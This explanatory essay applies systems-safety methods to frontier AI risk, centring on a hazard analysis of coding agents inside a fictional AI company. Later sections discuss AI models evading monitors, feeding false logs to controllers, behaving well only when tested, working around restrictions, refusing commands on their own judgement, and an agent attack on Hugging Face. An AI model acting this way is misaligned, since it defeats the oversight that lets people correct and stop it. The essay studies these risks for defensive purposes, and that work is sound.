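# Systems thinking as a method for analysing risk from frontier AI development

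## Systems thinking, security and international relations as ways to analyse risk

Systems thinking is a family of methods that explain a system's behaviour by the connections between its parts as well as by the parts themselves. Engineers, biologists and management researchers developed it over the twentieth century, and their successors have applied it to factories, cities, chemical plants and spacecraft. Some researchers now apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies and infrastructure that build and run them. The methods differ a good deal, but all are used to study how harm can arise when no single part has failed.

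In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show that an accident can happen even when no part fails. Investigators attributed the loss to an interaction between the landing legs and the onboard software. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for them. The software treated these signals as a sign that the craft had landed, as its requirements prescribed, and shut down the engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. By her definition, a part fails only when it does not meet its requirements, and both parts met theirs.

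The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a more complicated case because it also involved people and procedures. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reconstructs the sequence. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The operators had no training in start-ups and no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded.

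These events had earlier causes. Tests had once shown that the catalyst was harmless with ethylbenzene. Its composition then changed over time, but nobody repeated the tests, even though the change had already led to incidents at other Shell installations. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

Leveson's claim about Moerdijk is only that no physical safeguard broke before the vessels themselves gave way. More reliable parts would therefore have changed little, and a second copy of the protection system would have closed the outlet just as quickly. A sceptic can still fairly say that the designers, managers and inspectors failed.

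### Loops, delays and tight coupling

In *Thinking in Systems* (2008), the environmental scientist Donella Meadows defines a system as a set of interconnected elements organised in a way that achieves something. Sand scattered on a road is not a system, because adding or removing some still leaves sand on a road. A football team stays a team even when every player changes, as long as the rules and the aim remain. Similarly, an AI company that replaces its model every few months remains much the same system if it keeps its deadlines, permissions and reporting lines.

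In a reinforcing loop, a change sets off effects that enlarge it. Interest on savings, for example, increases the balance, which then earns more interest. Errors can build up in a similar way in AI development. People put a model's output on the web, developers collect it as training data, and the next model learns the old errors and adds its own. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes this loop and cites research in which training on the output of other models made new models worse in some circumstances. It also notes that such data was central to building DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. The loop exists, but a diagram of it does not show how strong it is.

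In a balancing loop, a change causes effects that counteract it. A thermostat turns on the furnace when a room cools and turns it off when the room is warm again. An AI company has a balancing loop if its monitors flag misbehaviour by a model, its staff cut the model's permissions in response, and the misbehaviour falls. Most sizeable systems contain both balancing and reinforcing loops, and their behaviour depends on which is stronger at the time.

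Delay, the time between a change and the response to it in a loop, often decides that contest. For example, people scald themselves in a slow shower when they turn up the heat, feel no change and turn it up again. The equivalent delay for AI is the time a government needs to notice a harm, agree on its cause and pass a rule. Kolt and colleagues warn that by the time people understand what a system does in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. In a hypothetical case where a harmful use doubles every four months and the rule against it takes a year, the problem will be eight times as large by the time the rule is in place.

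Emergence is behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its parts and is found in none of them alone. A traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Similarly, if several AI companies each drop a week of testing because their rivals have done so, the industry ends up with thin testing that none of them chose. *Thinking in Systems* gives the example of drug addiction, which persists through the combined actions of farmers who need income, users who want relief, police who enforce a ban and neighbours who mainly want to protect themselves.

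AI researchers also use the word in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. They call an ability "emergent" when a language model has it but smaller models of similar design do not. GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn a new task from a few demonstrations, but its smaller predecessors could not. Kolt and colleagues explain that such abilities surprise people because a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but this trend does not show which practical tasks the model will master. They compare these sudden gains in ability to water freezing.

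That claim is about one model as it grows, whereas emergence in the systems sense requires neither growth nor a sudden jump. Both senses apply inside a neural network, where an ability presumably comes from many small units acting together. The difference still matters in practice to a risk analyst, because a tester can find an emergent ability by examining a single model but could not find the traffic jam by examining a single car.

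An interaction effect is the difference between what two causes do together and the sum of what each does alone. For example, doses of alcohol and sleeping pills that a person would survive separately can kill in combination. Similarly, an AI model that is good at finding software flaws and has a network connection might be a threat to people's computers, even if a model with only the skill or only the connection would not be much of one.

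Parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is so little slack between them that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in, as when cars follow each other too closely on a motorway and one driver brakes. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, restricting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. AI development has so far tended towards tighter coupling. Many products run on the same foundation model, a general model that companies adapt to different uses, so a small defect in the model can reach all of them. Efficiency encourages tight coupling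 in both fields. Reusing a foundation model costs much less than building another, and tightly coupled designs often do more for the money, though Dulac and colleagues maintain that simpler, looser ones can usually reach the same basic goals.

### Two safeguards with a shared cause

A small calculation shows how much the connections can matter. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

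Suppose an AI company relies on two safeguards and harm follows only if both fail, so the harm is entirely an interaction effect. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that some shared cause disables both safeguards 5% of the time, and that each still fails 10% of the time overall. Write *q* for the chance that a safeguard fails by itself when the shared cause is absent. Then

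0.05 + 0.95 × *q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053.

Both safeguards fail whenever the shared cause strikes, and occasionally by coincidence when it does not:

0.05 + 0.95 × *q*² ≈ 0.053.

The chance of harm is about 5.3%, more than five times the first figure. A team that tests each safeguard separately will measure a 10% failure rate in both cases, so it will not be able to tell the cases apart.

The obvious fixes also help little. Adding a third safeguard of the same quality, which the same cause can disable, lowers the figure only to about 5.0%, whereas three independent safeguards would give 0.1%. Halving *q*, so that each safeguard fails half as often by itself, gives about 5.1%. Halving the probability of the shared cause gives about 2.8%, so almost all the benefit comes from finding out what the safeguards have in common.

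Many industrial accidents have had such causes. Leveson recounts how poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined the many protective measures at the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where someone had even turned off the refrigeration. An extra safeguard can even start an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium installed for added safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

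In AI, the model itself is a likely shared cause of failure. If a company uses one copy of a model to do a task and another to check the work, whatever misleads the first may well mislead the second. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety failures of systems built on foundation models may be correlated, and that an attack that works on one model can carry over to others with a similar architecture. A company would have to measure the correlation for any given pair of safeguards, because multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both fail assumes that the correlation is zero.

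### What the three traditions produce

The concepts above come from traditions that developed separately, and the kind of result an analyst gets depends on which tradition they choose.

System dynamics began in the mid-1950s, when managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle, which the ordinary business cycle did not account for. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had just moved to MIT's management school, worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that the rules themselves could produce the swings. His method represents a problem as stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which are the rates at which the stocks change. A computer updates both in small time steps, taking feedback and delays into account. The best-known product of the method is *The Limits to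 Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972), which modelled population, capital and resources. In the model, the economy collapsed during the twenty-first century under a wide range of assumptions.

System dynamics produces simulations. Unlike a causal loop diagram, a simulation can show which of several feedback loops dominates and when. Its results also depend on all of its builders' assumptions, including what they left out of the model and the values they chose for quantities that nobody has measured. A simulated collapse follows from the model's equations, which may not describe the world accurately.

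Systems safety engineering produces a list of hazards and the constraints that would prevent them. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate control, whereas older methods look for a chain of failures. Analysts draw a control structure, which maps who or what constrains each process, the commands they use and the feedback they rely on. The map includes managers and regulators as well as valves and software. Analysts then use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis built on STAMP, to search the map for commands that could lead to harm.

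There is some evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Leveson describes a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined its design using HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, which looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. The team recommended 436 actions, but none covered a missing valve cutoff that contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was operating. A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, applied STPA to the same design information and anticipated the fire's causes, with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time. However, the comparison covers only one plant, and the account comes from STPA's inventor, who says that very few scientific comparisons exist. An STPA list also does not rank its entries by likelihood, because STAMP measures risk by how well the controls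 enforce the constraints.

Not all safety researchers follow Leveson. Erik Hollnagel proposes Safety-II, which studies how everyday work goes right, as the basis for resilient systems. He contrasts it with Safety-I, his name for what engineers do now to prevent accidents. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his Safety-I has very little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The disagreement is partly about history, so an analyst can study how everyday work succeeds without accepting Hollnagel's description of the profession.

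Complexity science comes from physics, biology and the social sciences, and it describes patterns that recur in very different systems. In 1962 Herbert Simon defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer, even when the parts and the laws of their interaction are known. The two patterns that matter most for risk are cascades and thresholds. In a cascade, damage spreads from part to part, as when a power cut disables internet equipment that the power grid depends on, causing further power cuts. A threshold is a point past which a small further change has a large effect.

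Kolt and colleagues draw advice for governments from these patterns, above all to act early. They compare this to closing a border in a pandemic, which does most good before anyone has complete information and may do almost none afterwards. The analogy is reasonable, but it does not measure how far the spread has gone, and a government that always acted on incomplete information would sometimes cause serious disruption for no benefit. This tradition is the easiest of the three to apply to a new subject, and it makes the fewest definite claims.

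### Adversaries and states

Security and international relations have different starting points from systems thinking, and governments have used them to analyse risk for longer. The table compares all three approaches with the usual practice of testing one model at a time.

| | What it studies | What it asks | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems view | Parts and the connections between them | How can parts that each work produce harm together? | Opponents who study the defences and change their plans |
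| Security view | An adversary and the defences in its way | What does it want, what can it reach, and how will it adapt? | Harm that nobody intends |
| International relations view | States that answer to no higher authority | What will a state do when it cannot be sure of another's intentions? | What happens inside companies and machines |
| Model evaluation | One AI model | Can this model do a dangerous task? | Effects that depend on the model's surroundings |

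In the safeguards example, the shared cause occurs by chance 5% of the time. If an attacker learns what the cause is and can trigger it at will, both safeguards fail on every attempt, and the 5.3% estimate is useless. Leveson holds that STPA serves security as well as safety, because it identifies the scenarios that lead to a loss whether or not somebody intends them. STPA does identify those scenarios, but it does not necessarily show which one a capable opponent will pick, or what the opponent will try after the defenders close that one off. Security analysts spend much of their effort on those questions.

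Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, finds that much of existing international relations theory applies to AI. Realists expect states to view each other's military programmes with suspicion, and their concept of the security dilemma describes how one state's precautions become a threat to another. Institutionalists answer that shared rules, consultation and openness about technology can leave every party better off. Whether AI leads to an arms race depends largely on which school is right. Critical theorists ask who benefits from warnings about AI's dangers, and Burton's research suggests that warnings of existential threat serve political and commercial purposes, including funding for new military projects.

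He finds almost nothing written about the social and political causes and consequences of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. Computer scientists have, however, written at length about how such attacks work.

One event can call for all three views. For example, a company might release a model after cutting its safety tests short. A systems analyst would look for the deadlines and missing feedback that made the cut seem reasonable to everyone involved. A security analyst would ask which flaws the tests would have caught and who could exploit them. If the company hurried because its government feared a foreign rival, an international relations analyst would be needed to trace the cause, which lies outside the company.

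### Testing one model at a time

Developers and government institutes examine frontier AI mostly by testing individual models for dangerous capabilities. Testers give the model tasks from a field such as hacking or biology, often with tools and repeated attempts. They compare the results with a threshold the developer set in advance. A model that crosses the threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards, or to stay unreleased until it has them.

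This practice produces results that another team can check, which most diagrams of feedback loops do not. The tests can take place before release, when the model can still be held back, and it is clear who has to act on a bad score. Complexity science gives another reason for testing, because if the smooth curves of training do not show which abilities a model will gain, somebody has to test the model to find out. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which earlier models had managed 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that the problems would remain too hard for AI for several years.

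An evaluation score describes the model, but much of the risk depends on the system around it. The same model with the same score poses less risk in a company where a person can halt it within minutes than in one where only another copy of the model reads the logs. Developers also increasingly use AI models to judge the safety of other AI models, so evaluations can become part of a loop in which the judging model's errors carry over into the models it approves.

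Systems analysis still requires testing, and each depends on the other. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows calls the systems view complementary to the habit of taking things apart, not better than it. An analyst can list every dangerous command that an AI system might issue, but needs a capability evaluation to tell which of them the system can carry out.

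## A hazard analysis of coding agents inside an AI company

AI companies use their own models to write software, run experiments and maintain infrastructure, sometimes before they have finished testing the models. A coding agent is a model that does such work largely by itself, running commands and editing files for a few minutes to a day. It may edit files in the systems that train, test or monitor AI models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) asked whether methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing can find dangers in this use of coding agents that tests of the model would miss.

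The analysis focuses on loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Here, that means people can no longer audit or undo the AI's changes to the company's own code, infrastructure, evaluations or releases. By this definition, a company could lose control of an agent that had no hostile aims.

The company in the study is fictional. The researchers based it on legislation, research on controlling AI agents, and what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their safeguards. They do not claim that any real developer works exactly this way. They used this model to argue how a company could go wrong, and made no observations inside a real one.

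The analysis assumes the company has fairly strong safeguards. An AI monitor reads the agents' sessions, including their written reasoning. Another AI filters and summarises what the monitor flags, and a small team of people reads some of what remains. A person normally has to approve code before it joins the shared codebase, as well as any command outside a permitted list. Some agents work in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to other systems.

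OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review, and that staff escalated roughly 1,000 moderately serious cases over five months. Anthropic reported that people reviewed about thirty summaries a week. The researchers wanted to know what could still go wrong with this monitoring in place.

### Why the researchers did not use a fault tree

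Safety engineers have older and simpler tools for this kind of question. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a tank explosion, and works backwards through the combinations of failed parts that could produce it. If the analyst knows how often each part fails, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the event.

Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside because they trace accidents to failed parts and need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes a well-defined process whose designers had a clear intention for each step. The underlying problem, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their *STPA Handbook*, is that taking a system apart to analyse it works only when its parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways an analyst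 can examine one pair at a time. A coding agent breaks at least the condition about feedback loops, because it reads and builds on code it wrote earlier.

The older methods are still useful. A fault tree, for instance, would be a sensible way to study whether a stop command physically reaches the agent, since that depends on a few parts that either work or do not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers recommend working backwards from possible consequences to their causes when a frontier AI risk is very uncertain. Those researchers warn that this approach is poorly suited to non-linear interactions, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the choice of method an open problem.

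Quantitative risk modelling was the other obvious candidate. An analyst splits a threat into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines them. SaferAI, where one of the four authors works, has been able to do this for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks because security researchers have catalogued the steps of such attacks for many years. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are still immature. The authors therefore concluded that any number they produced would be a guess.

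### STAMP and the first three steps of STPA

STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control, and its basic unit is the control loop. A controller (a person, machine or organisation) issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses commands based on its process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. Thomas (2024) attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a process model that wrongly indicated the craft had landed.

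Leveson and Thomas give a more ordinary example from the University of Graz, where the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking although identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as a plane comes to a stop, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to give the pilots the missing feedback, since stronger pedals would have hidden the problem.

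STPA turns this model into a procedure with four steps. In the first, the analyst decides which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) illustrates this step with a company repairing a roof. The loss is a worker's life and the hazard is a fall from the unfenced edge. The company can put a fence on this roof but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof lies outside the system.

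Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis around the AI company. They listed six losses, including lost revenue, a damaged reputation and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. They also listed eight hazards, including an agent having more permissions than its task needs and an agent acting faster than its overseers can notice and respond. Harm to the rest of society appears only as a consequence of what happens inside the company, which keeps the work manageable but leaves out most of the people who might be harmed.

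The analysis covers hazard H-4 in the most detail, in which the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If this constraint fails, a further one requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can handle. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did and repair the damage before restarting it.

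The next step is to draw the control structure, which has the codebase at the bottom and three controllers above it: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The engineer gives the agent instructions and permissions, the agent writes code and runs commands, and the safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model.

The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Whether a command is safe usually depends on the situation. The safety team can create a hazard by failing to stop an agent that is producing harmful output, or by stopping one that is working normally. The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions across seven kinds of command. One of those linked to H-4 is a stop command that arrives after the agent has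 produced harmful output.

### A stop command that comes too late

The last step of STPA is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Carlucci and colleagues give two main explanations for the late stop. The safety team may see the problem and know what to do, but need approvals that take too long. Or the warning may be in the monitoring system but sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches the team. Either could happen even if every person and machine involved did its job as specified.

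The full list contains two more explanations. The warning may arrive among so many routine messages that the team doesn't notice it in time. The stop may also work as intended but come too late to stop the harm, because automated systems have already picked up the harmful code and passed it on.

A rough calculation shows how the two main delays combine. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and a person reviews a flagged session after 30 minutes, then needs another 30 to get permission to stop the agent. The agent takes 360 actions in that hour. If the company halves the time before review, the number falls to 270. If it then installs a model that works twice as fast, the number rises to 540, more than the original 360. Only the 30-minute delay before review comes from a real developer, and most of the actions would be harmless. But the example shows why the researchers connect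 a late stop to the match between safeguards and model, since a stop procedure that is adequate for one model can be too slow for the next.

The analysis also suggests a remedy, since one of its constraints requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output whenever the agent works faster than people can oversee it. If the company held code until the monitor had scored it, a slow review would be much less dangerous. But this would also slow down the work that the company uses agents to speed up, so managers would be under pressure to make exceptions.

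### What the published safety frameworks leave out

STPA works best when the analyst knows who controls what, but outsiders only partly know this about a real AI company. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) applies the same ideas to a description of how a system is supposed to work. Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, devised it for engineering projects that lack a detailed design but have a concept of operations, a document that sets out who is in charge, what they may do and what information they get back.

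AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks and model reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the relevant laws. They used these to build a table of 21 control relationships and marked each element as stated, implied or absent. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, to judge whether companies meet them. They do not tally these judgements, so their reported results concern what developers have published, and real practice may be better or worse.

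They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published material is fairly detailed about everyday enforcement, such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review. It is much thinner on who oversees these controls. Four important actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
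- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The researchers acknowledge that the companies may well have people who do these things, but they complain that nobody outside the companies can check. The complaint is most serious for risk assessments and incident reports, because the law requires them.

Everyday controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands are only as good as their rules, and the published documents also do not identify who writes or reviews those rules. The main later check is code review, which covers one change at a time. If staff grant fifty small exceptions over a year, each may pass review even though together they open up a system that was meant to stay closed.

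The researchers also found an imbalance in authority. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but the researchers found no one named as able to narrow the deployment again. Their table does give the same officer the power to authorise or restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. But no one is visibly assigned the power to pull back a model that is already in use, which the company would need to do in an emergency.

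### How normal work can wear down good controls

STPA and STECA look mainly for flaws in the design of the controls. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, is used to examine how normal variation could still add up to harm when the controls work as designed. FRAM comes from Erik Hollnagel, and Leveson disputes his Safety-II approach, so the study combines methods from two rival schools. According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, success and failure have the same sources. Working conditions never quite match the instructions, so people adjust, and their adjustments are usually why the work succeeds. Occasionally several adjustments reinforce each other, which *Introduction to FRAM* compares to resonance.

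An analyst using FRAM divides the work into functions and records what each one needs from the others. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. In four of them, a developer directs the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors watch the agent's activity. The other two are background functions that supply computing infrastructure and set policies. The researchers then asked what would happen if several functions were at the acceptable end of their normal range at once, and identified four patterns.

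The first pattern is correlated drift. The same policies shape the developer's work, the agent's permissions, the review and the monitoring. Over months, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so the controls weaken together.

Small changes of this sort can have a large combined effect. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous code changes, so that 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% get past all three. If each check drifts until it misses 20%, the combined figure rises to 0.8%, eight times the original, but an audit of any one check would show only that its misses had doubled. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic because AI monitors and AI reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

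A similar gap appears as soon as the company installs a new model, because the monitors and alert thresholds are still tuned to the old one. Passing every capability test would not help much if nobody had also checked whether the monitors could detect the new model's mistakes.

Codebase saturation is a reinforcing loop. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, so its own earlier work gradually becomes the standard for what looks normal. The same happens to tests and documentation. A consistent bias in the agent, such as treating a certain security check as redundant, can end up in the tests that were supposed to catch it. The loop would be weaker at a company where people wrote the important tests themselves. The study does not measure how strong the loop is.

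The last pattern concerns the human reviewer, who usually receives the agent's code with the agent's explanation of it. A reviewer who has just read a convincing explanation tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes, and may not ask whether it should do that at all. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this fairly cheaply by planting known errors in some changes, withholding the explanation from half of the reviewers and comparing how many errors each group finds.

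The researchers predicted all four patterns from a diagram and did not observe any of them at a company. They also discarded two other patterns. One, about information leaking out as a side effect of normal work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

The results fit together. STECA found no visible owner for the policies, and if they really had none, we would expect correlated drift. STPA found that a late warning can make a stop useless, and the FRAM diagram shows that monitors usually examine sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code.

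### A wider list of causes, and the cases it omits

Carlucci and colleagues analysed one arrangement. A few months earlier, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) had set out a table of causes that an analyst can work through for any system in which people oversee an AI. Fillingham worked on both projects.

The table follows the control loop. Some causes lie in the controller's decisions. Safety rules may be missing or out of date, or officials may relax them after a quiet period that was mostly luck. People may also fail to shut down a system when they know they should, because their organisation has come to depend on it. Other causes lie in what the controller believes. Overseers may underestimate a model and give it weak safeguards, or overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do. A model might also detect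 that it is being tested and behave well only then.

The AI can cause problems by pursuing goals other than the intended ones. Barrett and colleagues add the less familiar case of an AI that refuses a command because it correctly recognises that obeying would be dangerous. Obedience is usually safe, but an analyst who equates obedience with safety will miss this case. The remaining causes are wrong, late or missing commands and feedback between people and the AI.

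They also stress that control can become inadequate long before anything goes wrong. Following Leveson, they recommend regular audits and a formal check for new weaknesses whenever someone changes the system. Such a check would apply to the model swap.

The table covers only the simplest loop, in which people oversee one AI system already in operation. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or alter their own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. They also leave out the managers and regulators above the controller, and people who deliberately undermine it.

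These are large omissions for frontier AI. Developers already run agents in parallel, and AI models already monitor other AI models. Carlucci and colleagues go somewhat further, since their table of control relationships includes parallel agents that share code and findings. But their STPA diagram has only one agent, so it cannot show what several agents might do together that none would do alone.

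It is also unclear how far the approach extends to systems much more capable than people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no control structure could work for some future system, trying to draw one might persuade its designers not to build it. That would be useful if the analysts recognised that the diagram was unworkable, but a diagram that looked complete could persuade the designers to go ahead.

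### How much the method can establish

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and many more, in all comparisons made up to then. Leveson has since written that very few scientific comparisons exist, so the earlier claim needs caution. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their framework with alternatives and do not claim it is the best, but they cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI system in 2025 and found that it can identify causes that less structured analyses may miss.

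Carlucci and colleagues claim that tests of the model would not have produced their findings. This is almost certainly true, because such tests do not cover approval procedures or reviewers' habits. A harder test of the methods would be to give the same documents to an experienced security engineer with no training in STPA, who might well notice that 30 minutes is a long time for an agent that acts every few seconds. Nobody has run that comparison, so the study shows that the methods produce plausible findings about an AI company, but not how many of those findings a good engineer would have reached without them.

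The method also gives no probabilities, so someone at an AI company who received 22 unsafe commands, dozens of scenarios and 50 gaps in documentation would reasonably ask where to start. The researchers declined to rank them because estimates made from public documents would seem more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to people inside a company, who have incident records and know how much code each reviewer handles. This is fair, but it leaves the most useful part of the work undone. Some of that work could start soon, because a company can measure how long its stop commands take without first estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

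Different analysts would also draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, but reply that the methods open an analyst's judgements to inspection, even though they cannot remove them. For example, one of their eight hazards is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can respond. A stop command that comes too late seems to belong there, but their tables link it only to three other hazards. Readers can spot this and object because the tables are public. It would be harder to do this with an expert's overall impression.

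AI models also helped with the analysis. One generated about 250 scenarios, and another sorted them into about 30 types according to the text, although the table lists 35. The researchers checked the scenarios but warn that this help can skew which ones an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines this problem by applying STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model and a report released with unresolved errors. Asking a language model how people might lose control of language models is somewhat circular, since it could overlook the same things as the analyst and as the system being analysed.

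Relying on public documents limited the analysis less than the researchers had feared, because they found enough material to build a plausible structure and identify hazards. This reliance matters most for FRAM, which analysts are supposed to base on watching people work. Official descriptions show how managers imagine the work, so they would not mention a reviewer who approves forty changes in a morning. The researchers agree that only developers have the records to confirm drift or anchoring. Outsiders can only compare the patterns with real events, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

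Researchers also disagree somewhat about how well the methods fit AI. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and STECA almost unchanged, but had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because an agent varies as much as a person and works much faster. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. They concluded that the main steps carry over but need adapting, particularly where a model is hard to understand or people disagree about what counts as harm. An AI company's codebase is perhaps an easier case, since most of the company's staff would agree that they do not want to lose control of it.

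### An agent that acts on its controllers

FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid detection would break this assumption, but they argue that none of their four patterns requires such an agent. The patterns would therefore be worth fixing even if every model were well-meaning, but analysing hostile models requires other methods.

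Oliver Sourbut, who worked on models of this risk at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, discusses the hostile case in an essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*. He says a controller must sense, understand, decide and act. A developer, for example, senses what its agents are doing mainly through logs, so false logs would lead it to act on false information. In most engineering, the controlled process can do little to the people controlling it, but Sourbut argues that an AI can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it, whether someone directs it to or it is pursuing a goal of its own.

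Much of this could happen outside the company. AI systems might be used to lobby legislators, influence courts or spread propaganda, and so weaken the institutions that regulate AI. Automation could also weaken control from inside, without any hostility, because a company whose research is done mostly by AI has fewer employees who might notice, object to or report a problem. Sourbut therefore thinks of loss of control as a series of breaches, each of which makes the next one easier. He adds that AI could strengthen the same institutions, for instance by helping slow-moving regulators anticipate changes. He argues for these loops but offers no evidence on how strong they are or which would prevail.

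His argument does show where hazard analysis has to borrow from security. Carlucci and colleagues list scenarios such as misleading feedback and a process that works around its restrictions, but they do not predict which of them a capable agent would choose. An agent trying to get past several checks would also look for changes that all of them were likely to miss, rather than meeting the checks at random as the drift calculation assumed.

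Security analysts deal with this by attacking the system themselves. The fictional company already does some of this, because real developers have described exercises in which they instruct an agent to sabotage a piece of work and see whether the monitors detect it. Analysts can use hazard analysis to choose where to attack, including mundane places such as an approval queue, and then attack to test whether the weakness is real. However, a weak attacker can miss flaws that a more skilled one would find. The documents behind the study also describe security measures designed to resist outside criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not hostile states or skilled insiders. A highly capable agent with legitimate access might have more in common with a skilled insider than with the attackers these measures are designed to resist.

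### What companies would have to disclose

Two sets of rules already address some of these risks. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and summarise those assessments every quarter. Developers must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and protect whistleblowers. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, a legal category that includes loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues say neither defines loss of control precisely enough for regulators to oversee it consistently.

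Some of the gaps identified in the hazard analysis would be easy to close. A developer could state who has the authority to pause a model, who maintains the access policy and who writes the quarterly summary. This would take a few paragraphs and reveal little to an attacker. It would also let an outsider check whether each person responsible has the information and independence to do the job.

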